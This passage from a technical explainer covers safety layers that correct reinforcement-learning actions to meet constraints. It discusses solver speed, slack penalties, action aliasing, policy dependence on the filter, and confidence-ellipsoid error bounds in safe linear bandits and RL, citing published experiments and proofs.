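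Mestres and colleagues also compared plain enumeration with OSQP, a widely used general solver, on random problems. Enumeration was faster with many action components and few constraints, and OSQP was faster with few components and many constraints.

General solvers improve an answer step by step, so their running time is hard to predict. Autenrieb and colleagues compared their method, shift and clip, with two of MATLAB's general solvers on 2,560 random problems. With 32 action components, shift and clip took about 0.05 milliseconds and the general solvers about 0.5. One of the general solvers also failed on seven of the 1,920 feasible problems, all of them close to the point where no safe action remains, which is where a safety layer's failure matters most.

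Stopping the solver after a set number of iterations fixes its running time. Pham and colleagues always ran ten iterations, though their problems usually converged in about five. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) also run ten in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, where they use reinforcement learning to learn constraints that make the problem easy to solve. On a simulated cart with a pole, their filter needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per control step, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional filter that plans several steps ahead. However, their safety certificate assumes that the solver has converged, which ten iterations do not guarantee.

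Speed matters more during training because thousands of simulated environments may each need a correction at every step. The policy and simulator usually run on the GPU, so using a CPU solver would require copying data back and forth. *CuPIQP* (2026) is a general solver that avoids this copying by running on the GPU, where it handles many problems together.

For the nonlinear network that Dalal and colleagues tried first, the layer replaced the hard constraints with penalties and minimised

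½‖a* − a‖² + Σ wᵢ[cᵢ(s, a*) − Cᵢ]⁺

by gradient descent, where cᵢ(s, a*) is the network's prediction of the next signal. They rejected this because of the convergence problems described earlier and because someone has to tune a penalty weight wᵢ for every constraint.

### What CALOS gains and loses by approximating

CALOS offers both an exact solver and a faster approximation. Four of its five constraints keep the drone's predicted roll and pitch within 60 degrees. The fifth requires a measure of tilt error and rotation speed to fall at or above a minimum rate.

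The approximate version, CALOS-P, stacks the sensitivity vectors as the rows of a matrix A and puts the current excesses in a vector v, with zeros for satisfied constraints. It then subtracts

k Aᵀ(AAᵀ + δI)⁻¹v

from the torque, where k is an adjustable gain, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small positive damping number. The damping makes it possible to invert the matrix even when constraints are nearly parallel, but it also weakens the correction. In the first worked example, with k = 1 and δ = 0.01, one pass divides the excess of 0.2 by 0.06 instead of 0.05. The signal falls only to 1.033, so a sixth of the excess remains.

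Cesareo and colleagues trained a policy with each version in 4,096 parallel environments. On the training path, the approximate version had an average sideways error of 0.062 metres, the exact one 0.069 and an unprotected policy 0.157. When the drone started far from the path, which had not happened in training, both versions broke the roll limit:

| Method | Largest roll | Episodes with a violation | Longest violation |
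|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected policy | 116.9° | 4,096 | 6 steps |
| CALOS, approximate | 71.5° | 4,096 | 3 steps |
| CALOS, exact | 99.9° | 3,069 | 9 steps |

The exact solver found a solution at every step, so each torque it computed kept the predicted roll within 60 degrees. The real roll still reached almost 100 degrees, so either the predictions must have been wrong or the applied torque must have differed from the computed torque. The quadratic program has no bounds on torque, and a small change in predicted tilt requires a large torque because the program's sensitivities are proportional to the square of the time step. The motors may have been unable to deliver the required torques, which would make this another case of clipping, but the published results are not enough to confirm this. The two policies were also trained separately, so the table does not isolate the effect of the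 solver.

### When no action is safe

If the feasibility test fails, the quadratic program has no solution, and CALOS would use the policy's uncorrected action, clipped to the motors' range. This fallback is weak because it abandons all correction when the danger is greatest, though CALOS never needed it in the tests.

It is usually better to let each constraint exceed its limit by a slack εᵢ ≥ 0 and add a penalty of ρ times the sum of the slacks to the objective. If a safe action exists and ρ is larger than every multiplier in the original problem, the solution is unchanged. If no safe action exists, the layer balances the size of the violation against the size of the change in the action.

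For a single constraint, the penalty caps λ at ρ. In the first worked example λ was 4, so ρ = 5 leaves the correction unchanged. With ρ = 2, the layer outputs (0.6, 0.8), which has a predicted signal of 1.1, even though a safe action was available. When signals have different units, each also needs its own weight, or the layer may allow a dangerous pressure to avoid a harmless rise in temperature.

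*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* tested this with three simulated agents that had to avoid each other. Both the strict layer and the one with slack prevented all collisions under normal conditions. The researchers then made the task harder, either by starting the agents in unsafe positions or by disturbing their motion at every step. Over 8,000 training episodes, the average numbers of collisions were:

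| Condition | No layer | Strict constraints | Penalised slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

The strict program was infeasible at some point in 21% of episodes with unsafe starts and 57% of those with disturbances. When it was infeasible, it often could not correct the action, whereas the slack version still pushed the agents apart. It is unclear whether adding slack reduces reward, since the slack version earned less than the strict one with unsafe starts but about the same with disturbances.

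The published algorithm adds exploration noise after the correction, which can push a corrected action back over the limit. Adding the noise before the correction avoids this without extra computation, because the layer then checks the action the machine will carry out.

For a single signal, the designer can skip the penalty and use the action that gives the lowest prediction. The feasibility test has already computed this action, because it is the corner of the action range where every component lowers the signal as much as possible. Autenrieb and colleagues use this corner as a fallback when rounding errors prevent the program from confirming that its computed action is safe. But this fallback moves every component that affects the signal to its bound, even if the violation is tiny.

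A backup controller can also take over, but it should do so before the problem becomes infeasible, because if no action within the actuators' range satisfies the predicted limit, the backup's action does not either. The limit minus the lowest achievable prediction, which was 0.15 in the clipping example, measures the remaining control authority. The feasibility test can therefore trigger the backup earlier, when this difference falls below a chosen margin.

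### Units decide which action is nearest

The "nearest" safe action depends on the units of the action components, because Euclidean distance treats a change of 1 in any component as equally large. Measuring the second component of the first example in units ten times smaller changes the proposal from (1, 1) to (1, 10) and g to (0.2, 0.01). The physical system and the danger are the same, but the corrected action is now about (0.002, 9.95). In the original units this is (0.002, 0.995) instead of (0.2, 0.6), so almost the entire correction is now in the first component.

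Rescaling the components to equal ranges, as for the Gram matrix, removes this accident. The designer can also choose weights deliberately by minimising ½Σwⱼ(aⱼ* − aⱼ)², where j numbers the components. The formula then divides each component of g by its weight:

aⱼ* = aⱼ − λgⱼ/wⱼ, with λ = [gᵀa + c − C]⁺ / Σ(gⱼ²/wⱼ)

A component with a large weight moves less. This is useful when changes to one control should be kept small, for example because varying a compressor's speed often wears it out. Any positive weights give an action that meets the predicted limit, so the weights affect performance more than safety. They also affect safety when the model is inaccurate, because they determine which component the layer relies on to meet the limit.

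### When the action barely affects the signal

The length of the correction is the predicted excess divided by ‖g‖, so it grows without limit as ‖g‖ approaches zero. With an excess of 0.02 and a ‖g‖ of 0.001, the action must change by 20, which is ten times the range of a component bounded by −1 and 1. When ‖g‖ is this small, small errors in g cause large changes in the action. If the estimated g also has the wrong sign, the layer makes an extreme correction in the wrong direction.

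Including the actuator bounds keeps the action within range, but the problem may then be infeasible. A linear slack penalty with weight ρ also caps the correction at ρ‖g‖. In this example λ is 20,000, so ρ = 1,000 would reduce the correction from 20 to 1 and leave most of the excess. No fixed ρ is large enough to enforce the limit at every sensitivity, because λ grows as 1/‖g‖².

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* penalises the square of the slack instead, which keeps the closed form. The only change is an extra term in the denominator:

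λ = [gᵀa + c − C]⁺ / (gᵀg + σ²/κ)

Here κ is the penalty weight, and σ measures the disagreement among several networks that predict safety. As g approaches zero, the correction now shrinks to zero instead of growing. For one constraint, the formula matches the damped pseudo-inverse with k = 1 and δ = σ²/κ, so it also leaves part of the excess uncorrected whenever σ is positive.

The choice of σ weakens the correction where the networks disagree more. This avoids large corrections based on an unreliable prediction, but gives the least protection in unfamiliar states. A designer who wants more caution there can use a fixed damping term and add the uncertainty to the margin, so that the layer intervenes earlier when the networks disagree.

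## Training the policy with the safety layer in place

When the layer changes an action during training, the learning program has both the action the policy proposed and the one the machine carried out. The programmer has to decide which to store and which to credit with the reward. A poor choice doesn't weaken the layer's protection, but it can cause the policy to keep proposing actions that would violate a constraint until training ends.

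### Part of the environment or part of the policy

Most algorithms for continuous control train two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from a given action in a given state. To improve the actor, the program computes the critic's gradient with respect to the action and adjusts the actor's weights so that its action moves in that direction. DDPG, the algorithm used in Dalal and colleagues' experiments, works this way.

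Training can treat the safety layer as part of the environment. The program then stores each proposed action with the reward and next state that the corrected action produced, and the critic evaluates the proposed actions. The learning algorithm needs no changes, but the critic has to learn the effect of the correction from data.

Training can also treat the safety layer as the last layer of the policy. The program then stores the corrected action, the critic evaluates only corrected actions, and the actor's gradient passes back through the correction by the chain rule. The critic's training target includes the estimated value of the next action, so the program has to correct that action too.

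An on-policy algorithm learns only from actions that the current policy produced, so it must store the action the policy proposed, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training*. An off-policy algorithm can learn from any recorded action, so it can store either the proposed action or the safety layer's corrected one.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, store both the proposed and the corrected action. Their constraint is linear in the action and learned from logged runs, much like that of Dalal et al. (2018). They train the critic on executed actions but update the actor using the critic's value for the uncorrected proposal. The critic has no data on what unsafe actions lead to, so its estimates for those actions are extrapolations. The method relies on a penalty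 on predicted violations to keep the actor from following these estimates too far.

### Action aliasing

Suppose an action has two components and a limit keeps the first at or below 0.2. The return is −(a₁² + a₂²), so the best action is (0, 0). The safety layer corrects the proposals (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5) to the same action, (0.2, 0.5). Both proposals therefore lead to the same next state and reward, although the second is much further outside the limit. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

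If the layer is part of the policy, aliasing appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one. For one active constraint, this is

I − ggᵀ/gᵀg

Here g is fixed because it depends only on the state. Multiplying the Jacobian by g gives g − g = 0, so the correction removes any part of the gradient that points along g. In the example, g = (1, 0), so the Jacobian deletes the first component of a gradient and keeps the second.

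At the corrected action (0.2, 0.5), the critic's gradient is (−0.4, −1), so both components should decrease. Multiplying by the safety layer's Jacobian leaves (0, −1). Training therefore brings the second component of the proposed action to zero but leaves the first at 0.9. The machine keeps executing (0.2, 0), even though (0, 0) is better and also safe. Updates from other states, where the policy's proposals may be safe, could still happen to lower the first component, because they change the same weights.

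A perfect critic has the same problem if the layer is part of the environment. For every proposal with a₁ above 0.2, the true return is −(0.04 + a₂²), which doesn't depend on a₁, so the gradient is again (0, −1). But a real critic is a smooth network fitted to limited data, so it tends to round off the bend at 0.2, and the remaining slope may move the policy's proposals back below 0.2. The Jacobian has no such error, so it gives no slope in a₁.

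Each additional independent active constraint removes another direction from the gradient. The whole gradient vanishes when two such constraints are active on a two-component action, or one on a single-component action. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls this the zero-gradient issue and illustrates it with a policy that outputs a single number.

### Both routes have the same best policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare the two approaches assuming that every state the system visits has at least one safe action, that the safe actions form a convex set, and that the layer picks the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposes. Their gradient analysis covers only algorithms that follow directly from the standard policy gradient formulas, not popular variants such as PPO and SAC.

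The two routes differ only in whether the safety layer's correction is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. The best achievable return from any state is provably the same on both. In each case, the actor proposes an action, the layer corrects it, and the corrected action leads to a reward and a next state, so a given actor earns the same return. Every safe policy is also available on both routes, because the layer leaves safe actions unchanged.

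The proof also applies to a learned linear constraint model, because it doesn't require the safe set to be correct, as long as the model stays fixed and some action always satisfies it. But the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy with either method.

For some algorithms, the two routes are identical even in practice. A2C draws its actions from a probability distribution and its critic evaluates only states, so if both versions start with the same weights, every later update is the same. The routes differ for TD3, an improved version of DDPG whose critic evaluates actions.

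### Remedies for aliasing

A common remedy when the layer is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w‖a − a*‖²

where a is the proposal, a* is the corrected action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the proposal (0.9, 0.5) costs 0.49. The penalty has a slope of 1.4 in the first component, so the policy now has a reason to reduce it. This also changes the objective, since the agent gives up some reward to avoid future corrections.

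When the safety layer is treated as part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the gradient lost through the layer's Jacobian. Programmers instead add the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions directly to the actor's loss. This term doesn't account for corrections at later steps, and its gradient shrinks to zero at the constraint boundary, so it can't push the policy further into the safe region.

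Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, the penalty critic, which estimates the discounted sum of present and future penalties for a proposed action. The actor follows the main critic's gradient through the safety layer and subtracts the penalty critic's gradient, which bypasses the layer. In their illustrations, the added loss stopped the policy at the boundary, while the penalty critic moved it into the interior.

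*Escaping from Zero Gradient* avoids differentiating the layer by using a Frank–Wolfe step, which moves from one feasible action part of the way towards the feasible action furthest along the critic's gradient. In the example, if both components range from −1 to 1, that action is (−1, −1). Moving a tenth of the way there from (0.2, 0.5) gives (0.08, 0.35), and the method trains the actor to output this instead. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) lists this method and penalty terms as ways around the zero gradient.

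### How the remedies performed

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times, tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and tested every trained policy with 10 random seeds. The table shows TD3's mean test returns with the best weight for each remedy. Values closer to zero are better.

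| Task | Layer in environment | With reward penalty | Layer in policy | With added loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the layer in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. Either remedy improved the results on every task. The reward penalty was less reliable, since every penalty weight gave a lower return than no penalty on the pendulum and the building. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 in the navigation task, so small differences in the table mean little.

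The added loss worked best in navigation, where an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal and the best safe action is often on the boundary of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other tasks, where the best action is often well inside the set.

With A2C, the reward penalty improved the pendulum return from −177 to −25 at the best weight, and the added loss improved it to about −7. In navigation, every remedy made A2C worse. Its return fell from −19.5 to −22.0 with the lightest reward penalty and to −56.1 with the heaviest.

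Training TD3 with the layer in the policy took about 4 to 12 times as long, because the program used a general-purpose library to differentiate the projection. A layer with one linear constraint should avoid most of this slowdown, since its Jacobian is the short formula above.

In these experiments, Markgraf and colleagues computed invariant sets from known equations for the pendulum and quadrotor, used reachability analysis for the building, and derived the navigation constraints from the obstacles' positions. None of these safe sets came from logs, so the results don't show how well a policy learns when the layer's own predictions are wrong.

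### Scaling the action instead of projecting it

In *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025) multiply each component of the policy's proposed action by its own factor between 0 and 1. A regulator network computes the factors from the state, the proposed action and a cost critic's estimate of future violations. The regulator's loss decreases as the predicted cost falls, and a logarithmic term keeps the network from shrinking every action to zero. They store the scaled action and train the critics on it.

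During actor updates, no gradient passes through the regulator, so the factors act as constants. The Jacobian is then a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, which weakens the gradient without eliminating any of its components.

In tests on five simulated robots with speed limits, the method's total cost during training was up to 126 times lower than that of PPO-PID, an algorithm that limits expected cost. But violations continued. In a separate noise test, the cumulative cost reached 412 after a million steps even without added noise. The regulator also learns from violations as they happen, so it can't protect reliably at the start.

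Scaling also fails when a smaller action is not safer. The cart in the earlier drift example had to brake with an acceleration of at most −0.69. If the policy outputs full acceleration, multiplying it by a positive factor cannot produce braking. Dawood and colleagues leave to future work the costs that don't depend on the size of the action.

*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses ray scaling, which shortens a step along its own direction until it just meets the limit. The method is designed for flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into a robot's next actions through a series of small steps. If a step goes from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.5) and its first component must be at most 0.2, ray scaling moves the endpoint to (0.2, 0.11), whereas projection moves it to (0.2, 0.5). The blend with a backup controller in the previous section is the same operation, with the backup action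 as the starting point.

The Jacobian of a shortened step is

α(I − dgᵀ/gᵀd)

where α is the fraction of the step that remains. This matrix also loses one direction, because doubling the length of d leaves the result unchanged. Gradients can turn the step so that the result slides along the boundary, but a gradient that points straight back from the boundary still vanishes. Ray scaling therefore has an aliasing problem of its own.

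Ma and colleagues trained their policies on demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. They took the limits from the smallest and largest joint positions and the largest joint movements in those demonstrations, so "safe" here means staying within the demonstrated range. With ActSafeGuard, every step stayed within the limits. Without it, a policy based on the robot model π0.5 met the position limits in only 51% of steps, although all its training examples met them. With ActSafeGuard, the average success rate on four tasks rose from 75% to 80% for π0.5 and fell from 83% to 82% for a second model, Fast-WAM.

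They also blocked the gradient through the scaling factor during training. The success rate fell from 98% to 3% for placing a shoe, with limits on position and speed, but only from 97% to 95% for placing a cup, with limits on position alone. Dawood and colleagues block the same kind of gradient and still get good returns, so the gradient's importance seems to depend on the task and the training method.

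### When the policy leaves the logs behind

As the agent learns, it visits different states from those in the logs. The old controller may have kept a room well below its temperature limit, while the new policy saves energy by running close to it. Aliasing adds to this shift, because a policy that keeps pushing towards the predicted limit spends much of its time exactly at it. The model then makes most of its important predictions in states where the logs contain little data.

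Kushwaha and Biron warn that a margin based on logged prediction errors may be wrong for this reason, and recommend comparing it with the actual errors throughout training. Their margin covers 95% of the held-out errors. If this still holds for the new policy, the error should exceed the margin on about 50 of every 1,000 steps. A count of 150 would strongly suggest that the model no longer fits the states the agent visits. It helps to count the steps near the limit separately, because many easy predictions elsewhere can hide the problem.

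Dalal and colleagues gained nothing from refitting the constraint model. Their random-action logs were spread across the permitted region, so their agent had few unfamiliar states to enter. Logs from a well-regulated plant may not have such broad coverage. For such a plant, refitting makes sense when the model's errors near the limit grow, when the agent enters a region with few records, or when wear or repair changes the machine.

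Refitting the constraint model requires the executed actions rather than the policy's proposals. Suppose the safety layer corrects proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2. The next safety signal is the same in both cases, so a model fitted to the proposals would estimate a sensitivity of zero, and the layer would stop correcting.

Refitting also affects the critic's data. Suppose the old layer corrected a proposed action of 0.9 to 0.2, and the new layer corrects it to 0.1. An old record that pairs the proposal 0.9 with the outcome of 0.2 is now misleading, though a record that pairs the executed action 0.2 with its outcome is still accurate. Storing both actions lets the engineer refit the model and keep usable data for the critic, but a critic that evaluates proposals needs new records after each refit. Refitting occasionally, between episodes, is therefore better than changing the layer at every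 step. The old logs should stay in the training set, and the new model should replace the old one only if it predicts recent held-out steps better.

### Signs of trouble

The layer should usually intervene on a smaller share of steps as the agent learns. In Dalal and colleagues' video of the spaceship in a corridor, corrections become rarer during training. But in Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, a TD3 agent trained with the layer in the environment and no penalty still needed an average of 194 corrections per test episode. An agent trained with the heaviest penalty needed an average of 46 and earned more reward.

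The correction rate can stay high even when learning has succeeded, because the best safe action may lie on the limit. Frequent small corrections suggest a policy working close to the limit, while large corrections that don't shrink suggest aliasing or a model that is too cautious.

A low correction rate can be misleading. With the heaviest reward penalty, the TD3 pendulum agent needed no corrections, but its return was −45.5, compared with −11.5 without a penalty. The rate can also fall because a refitted model underestimates the sensitivity, in which case violations rise. A heavier penalty does not always reduce the rate. For A2C in the navigation task, the two heaviest penalties raised it from 57 corrections per episode to 100.

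Rapid swings in the executed action are another warning, since they can mean that the policy keeps proposing actions beyond the limit and the layer keeps correcting them. Frequent use of slack means that often no available action satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and Biron had no violations on a cart-pole task, but on simulated running and walking robots they found large prediction errors and frequent slack, which limited the filter's effect.

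### Removing the layer after training

A policy trained with a safety layer may depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a figure-eight path, using a filter that plans 20 steps ahead with a known model. They subtracted α times the filter's squared correction from the reward, then tested each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

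| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with the best return under the filter could barely do the task without it. At α = 10, the average return didn't change, but returns varied much more from run to run. Every policy violated the constraints once the filter was off, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. No policy violated the constraints in testing with the filter on.

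Adding a filter only after training (first row) reduced the policy's return by about a tenth, because the policy had never learned to work with the corrections. An engineer who plans to run the machine with a safety layer should therefore train with the same layer and leave it in place afterwards, even if it has almost stopped intervening.

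## What can be proved about one step

The only theorem in the 2018 paper is about the learned model. Dalal and colleagues state the correction problem using the action's true effect, replace that effect with the model's prediction, and prove that their formula solves the resulting problem. The corrected action is therefore the closest one to the policy's proposal that meets the limit according to the model. The proof is correct apart from the mistake in choosing among several signals. The theorem would hold even for a network with random weights, because the proof doesn't involve the true system. A guarantee about the true system also needs a bound on the model's error.

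### The basic guarantee

Let ĉ(s, a) be the predicted next signal and c(s') the true one. Suppose that, for the action a* that the machine carries out, the prediction is too low by at most ε:

c(s') ≤ ĉ(s, a*) + ε

Suppose also that the layer lowers the limit by ε, so that ĉ(s, a*) ≤ C − ε. Then

c(s') ≤ (C − ε) + ε = C

and the next signal respects the limit. This is the whole proof. It works for any model, linear or not. Only underestimates of the signal matter, because an overestimate just makes the layer more cautious.

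The error bound has to hold for the executed action, which may be far from the one the policy proposed. The model must also predict that some action meets the lowered limit, C − ε. If the model's error is at most ε in both directions, such an action exists whenever some action truly keeps the signal at or below C − 2ε, because the model's prediction for that action is at most C − ε. Model error can therefore reduce the usable range of the signal by up to 2ε.

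The cart with the braking-distance signal meets both conditions. If its linear model has exact coefficients, ε is just the curvature error, 0.005. Full braking lowers the predicted signal to 0.005 below the current one at every speed, so at least one action meets the lowered limit whenever the current signal is at most 1.

If the system has random disturbances, ε has to cover these too. Dalal and colleagues assume a deterministic system, and suggest using the expected next signal when the system is random. But if the noise is normally distributed, a signal whose expected value is exactly at the limit will exceed the limit half the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the layer would have to lower the limit by about 0.023 to reduce this to 1%, even if it predicted the expected signal perfectly.

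### Why a low average error is not enough

The model's average error on held-out records is not enough to set ε. A root-mean-square error of 0.01, for example, is consistent with an error of 0.05 on up to 4% of the records, because 0.04 × 0.05² = 0.01². Those could be the records near the limit, where an error does the most harm.

The policy and the layer also tend to select actions for which the model underestimates the signal. Suppose 20 actions would each raise the signal to 1.02, over a limit of 1, and the model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each action has a 2.3% chance of looking safe, but the chance that at least one does is 37%. If that action also earns a high reward, the policy will learn to repeat it.

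The layer's corrections can also fall outside the range of actions in the data. If operators only used accelerations between −0.3 and 0.3, the curvature error in the cart's records never exceeds 0.00045. In an emergency the layer commands full braking, where the error is 0.005, about 11 times as large.

An error bound therefore needs assumptions beyond a good fit. The main options differ in what they assume and in what they guarantee:

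| Source of ε | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ellipsoid | Known features, an effect exactly linear in them, limited noise | Holds for all states and actions at once, with probability 1 − δ |
| Gaussian process | Known kernel, known bound on the function's complexity | The same |
| Lipschitz constant | Known constant, dense records, no noise | Certain |
| Conformal prediction | New steps resemble the held-out ones statistically | Holds for a new step with probability 1 − δ |
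| Ensemble spread | None that would be sufficient | None |

### Known features and a confidence ellipsoid

Suppose an engineer knows in advance d features φ(s, a), numbers computed from the state and action, such that the change in the signal is a weighted sum of them plus noise η:

c(s') − c(s) = θᵀφ(s, a) + η

Only the weights θ are unknown. For the cart, the features v, a, va and a² satisfy this equation exactly, with weights 0.1, 0.005, 0.1 and 0.005.

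Least squares with a small penalty λ on large weights gives an estimate θ̂. Let V be the Gram matrix of the logged features, without subtracting averages, plus λ on each diagonal entry. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights then lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ) ≤ β²

β = R√(d log((1 + nL²/λ)/δ)) + S√λ

Here n is the number of records, R is the scale of the noise (its standard deviation, if it is normal), L is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and S is a known bound on the length of θ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error of any prediction is then at most

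ε(s, a) = β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

The square root is the length of φ in the inverse Gram norm. It is small when φ points in a direction that the logs cover well, and large otherwise.

The earlier example had 100 records, noise of 0.01 and two action components, one of which had barely varied. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.01, L² = 2, S = 0.1 and a known drift, β is about 0.064. For an action one unit from the typical logged action, ε is 0.013 along the component that varied widely and 0.125 along the other. Both are about three times the two-standard-error margin. The ellipsoid is wider because it holds for all states and actions at once and for any number of records. The risk δ applies to the whole run, so it doesn't grow from step to step.

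Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) proved the inequality behind this ellipsoid in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. Most of the estimate's error comes from the sum of φη over all records. For any fixed direction, the proof uses this sum to construct a positive quantity whose expected value is at most 1. The average of this quantity over all directions exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Each step of the argument requires the feature vector to be fixed before its noise appears.

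Under the 2011 bound, an agent may choose its next action using everything it has seen so far. The confidence ellipsoid in statistics textbooks does not allow this because, according to *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023), it fails when the inputs are not fixed in advance or when the noise is not independent and identically distributed. The 2011 bound does require noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, a condition that *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) relaxes.

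With this ε, the safety layer must enforce ĉ(s, a) + β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) ≤ C. If the features are linear in the action, the safe region is still convex, but its boundary is curved, so the short projection formula no longer applies. A designer can either solve a second-order cone program or keep the formula by using the largest ε over the whole action range, which is more cautious.

### Safe linear bandits

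Researchers first used these ellipsoids for safety in bandits, which are decision problems without a changing state. In each round, the learner picks an action and observes a noisy result.

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) let the constraint depend on the same unknown weights as the loss the learner is trying to minimise. The learner never observes the constraint's value and has to infer it from the losses. It first picks random actions small enough to be safe for any weights of length up to S. It then chooses only actions that are safe for every weight vector in the confidence ellipsoid.

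The learner's regret is the total amount by which it does worse than the best safe action. Over T rounds, regret grows roughly as √T if the best action lies a known distance inside the limit, but the proven bound is weaker, T^(2/3), if that action lies exactly on the limit. The second case applies to a cooling plant that saves the most energy at its highest permitted temperature.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) starts from one known safe action and combines it with exploratory ones to enlarge the safe set. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019), the learner receives a noisy measurement of the constraint in every round, which is the setting closest to a machine with a sensor for its safety signal. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) notes that some later work requires the constraint to hold only in expectation. Other papers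 require it to hold with high probability.

### From bandits to reinforcement learning

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) extended the method to systems with states. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward, the safety cost and the transition probabilities are all linear in the same known features φ(s, a). The safety cost must stay at or below C at every step. In every state, the agent knows one safe action a₀ and its cost C₀, which is strictly below C.

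To judge an action, the agent splits its feature vector into two parts. One is a multiple k of the safe action's feature vector, and its cost is exactly kC₀. The remainder, φ⊥, is at right angles to that vector, and only its cost has to be learned. The agent accepts the action if

kC₀ + γ̂ᵀφ⊥ + β√(φ⊥ᵀV⁻¹φ⊥) ≤ C

where γ̂ holds the estimated cost weights and V now comes from the remainders alone. If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the left side is at least the true cost, so every accepted action is safe. The set of accepted actions is never empty, because a₀ has k = 1 and no remainder, which makes the left side C₀.

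The safety proof holds however the agent chooses an action within this set, so a safety layer could project a policy's proposed actions onto the set and keep the guarantee. Amani and colleagues' agent instead picks the action in the set with the highest optimistic value, which is its estimated future reward plus a bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus has to be larger than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the best safe action may still be outside the accepted set. Suppose the best action's cost is uncertain by w. The agent can then certify a blend that lies at least a fraction

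(C − C₀) / (C − C₀ + 2w)

of the way from the known safe action to the best one. With C − C₀ = 0.2 and w = 0.1, this is half the way, and with w = 0.01 it is 91%. To make up for the missing part, the agent multiplies the usual bonus by 2H/(C − C₀) + 1, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The largest value of this factor over all states and steps is κ.

With high probability, the agent never breaks the limit, and its regret over T steps is at most of the order κ√(d³H³T), ignoring logarithms. Apart from the factor κ, this bound matches those of the best methods without safety constraints. For H = 10, κ is 101 if the known safe action is 0.2 below the limit and 1,001 if it is only 0.02 below, so the regret guarantee is much weaker when the safe action is close to the limit. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and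 Shroff, 2023) proves in a related setting that some dependence on this distance is unavoidable for any safe algorithm.

Amani and colleagues can drop the assumption that C₀ is known only if the agent repeats the safe action to measure its cost. For 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.5, their formula gives about 590 to 2,360 repetitions for a given state and step.

The regret proof also requires the features to be star-convex, meaning that every blend of the safe action and any other action is available. Without intermediate actions, the agent might never learn that a distant action is safe. A version with random policies avoids this requirement, but it limits only the expected cost over the agent's random choice. In a test on a simulated frozen lake, the cost was the probability of moving to a dangerous square and the limit was 0.1, so a policy that counted as safe could still move the agent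 to a dangerous square.

In a separate simulation with five features, the original algorithm never violated the limit in 10,000 episodes, while an unsafe algorithm that subtracted the cost from its reward did. However, Amani and colleagues treated β as a tuning parameter in their experiments, so these results don't test the value that the proof requires.

### A correction in 2025

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found an error in the regret proof. The proof must hold for every value function the agent might compute, so it covers them with a finite list of close approximations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a small change in the estimated values changes their maximum only slightly. Here the agent maximizes over a safe set that also depends on the data, and a small change in that set can remove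 the best action.

For example, suppose the available actions are the numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, and larger actions give more reward. If the estimated limit drops from just above 2/3 to just below it, the best permitted action falls from about 2/3 to 1/3. With star-convex features there are no such gaps, and Roknilamouki and colleagues repair the proof, which adds a factor of √log(1/C) to the regret bound. The error doesn't affect the safety proof, which relies only on the ellipsoid.

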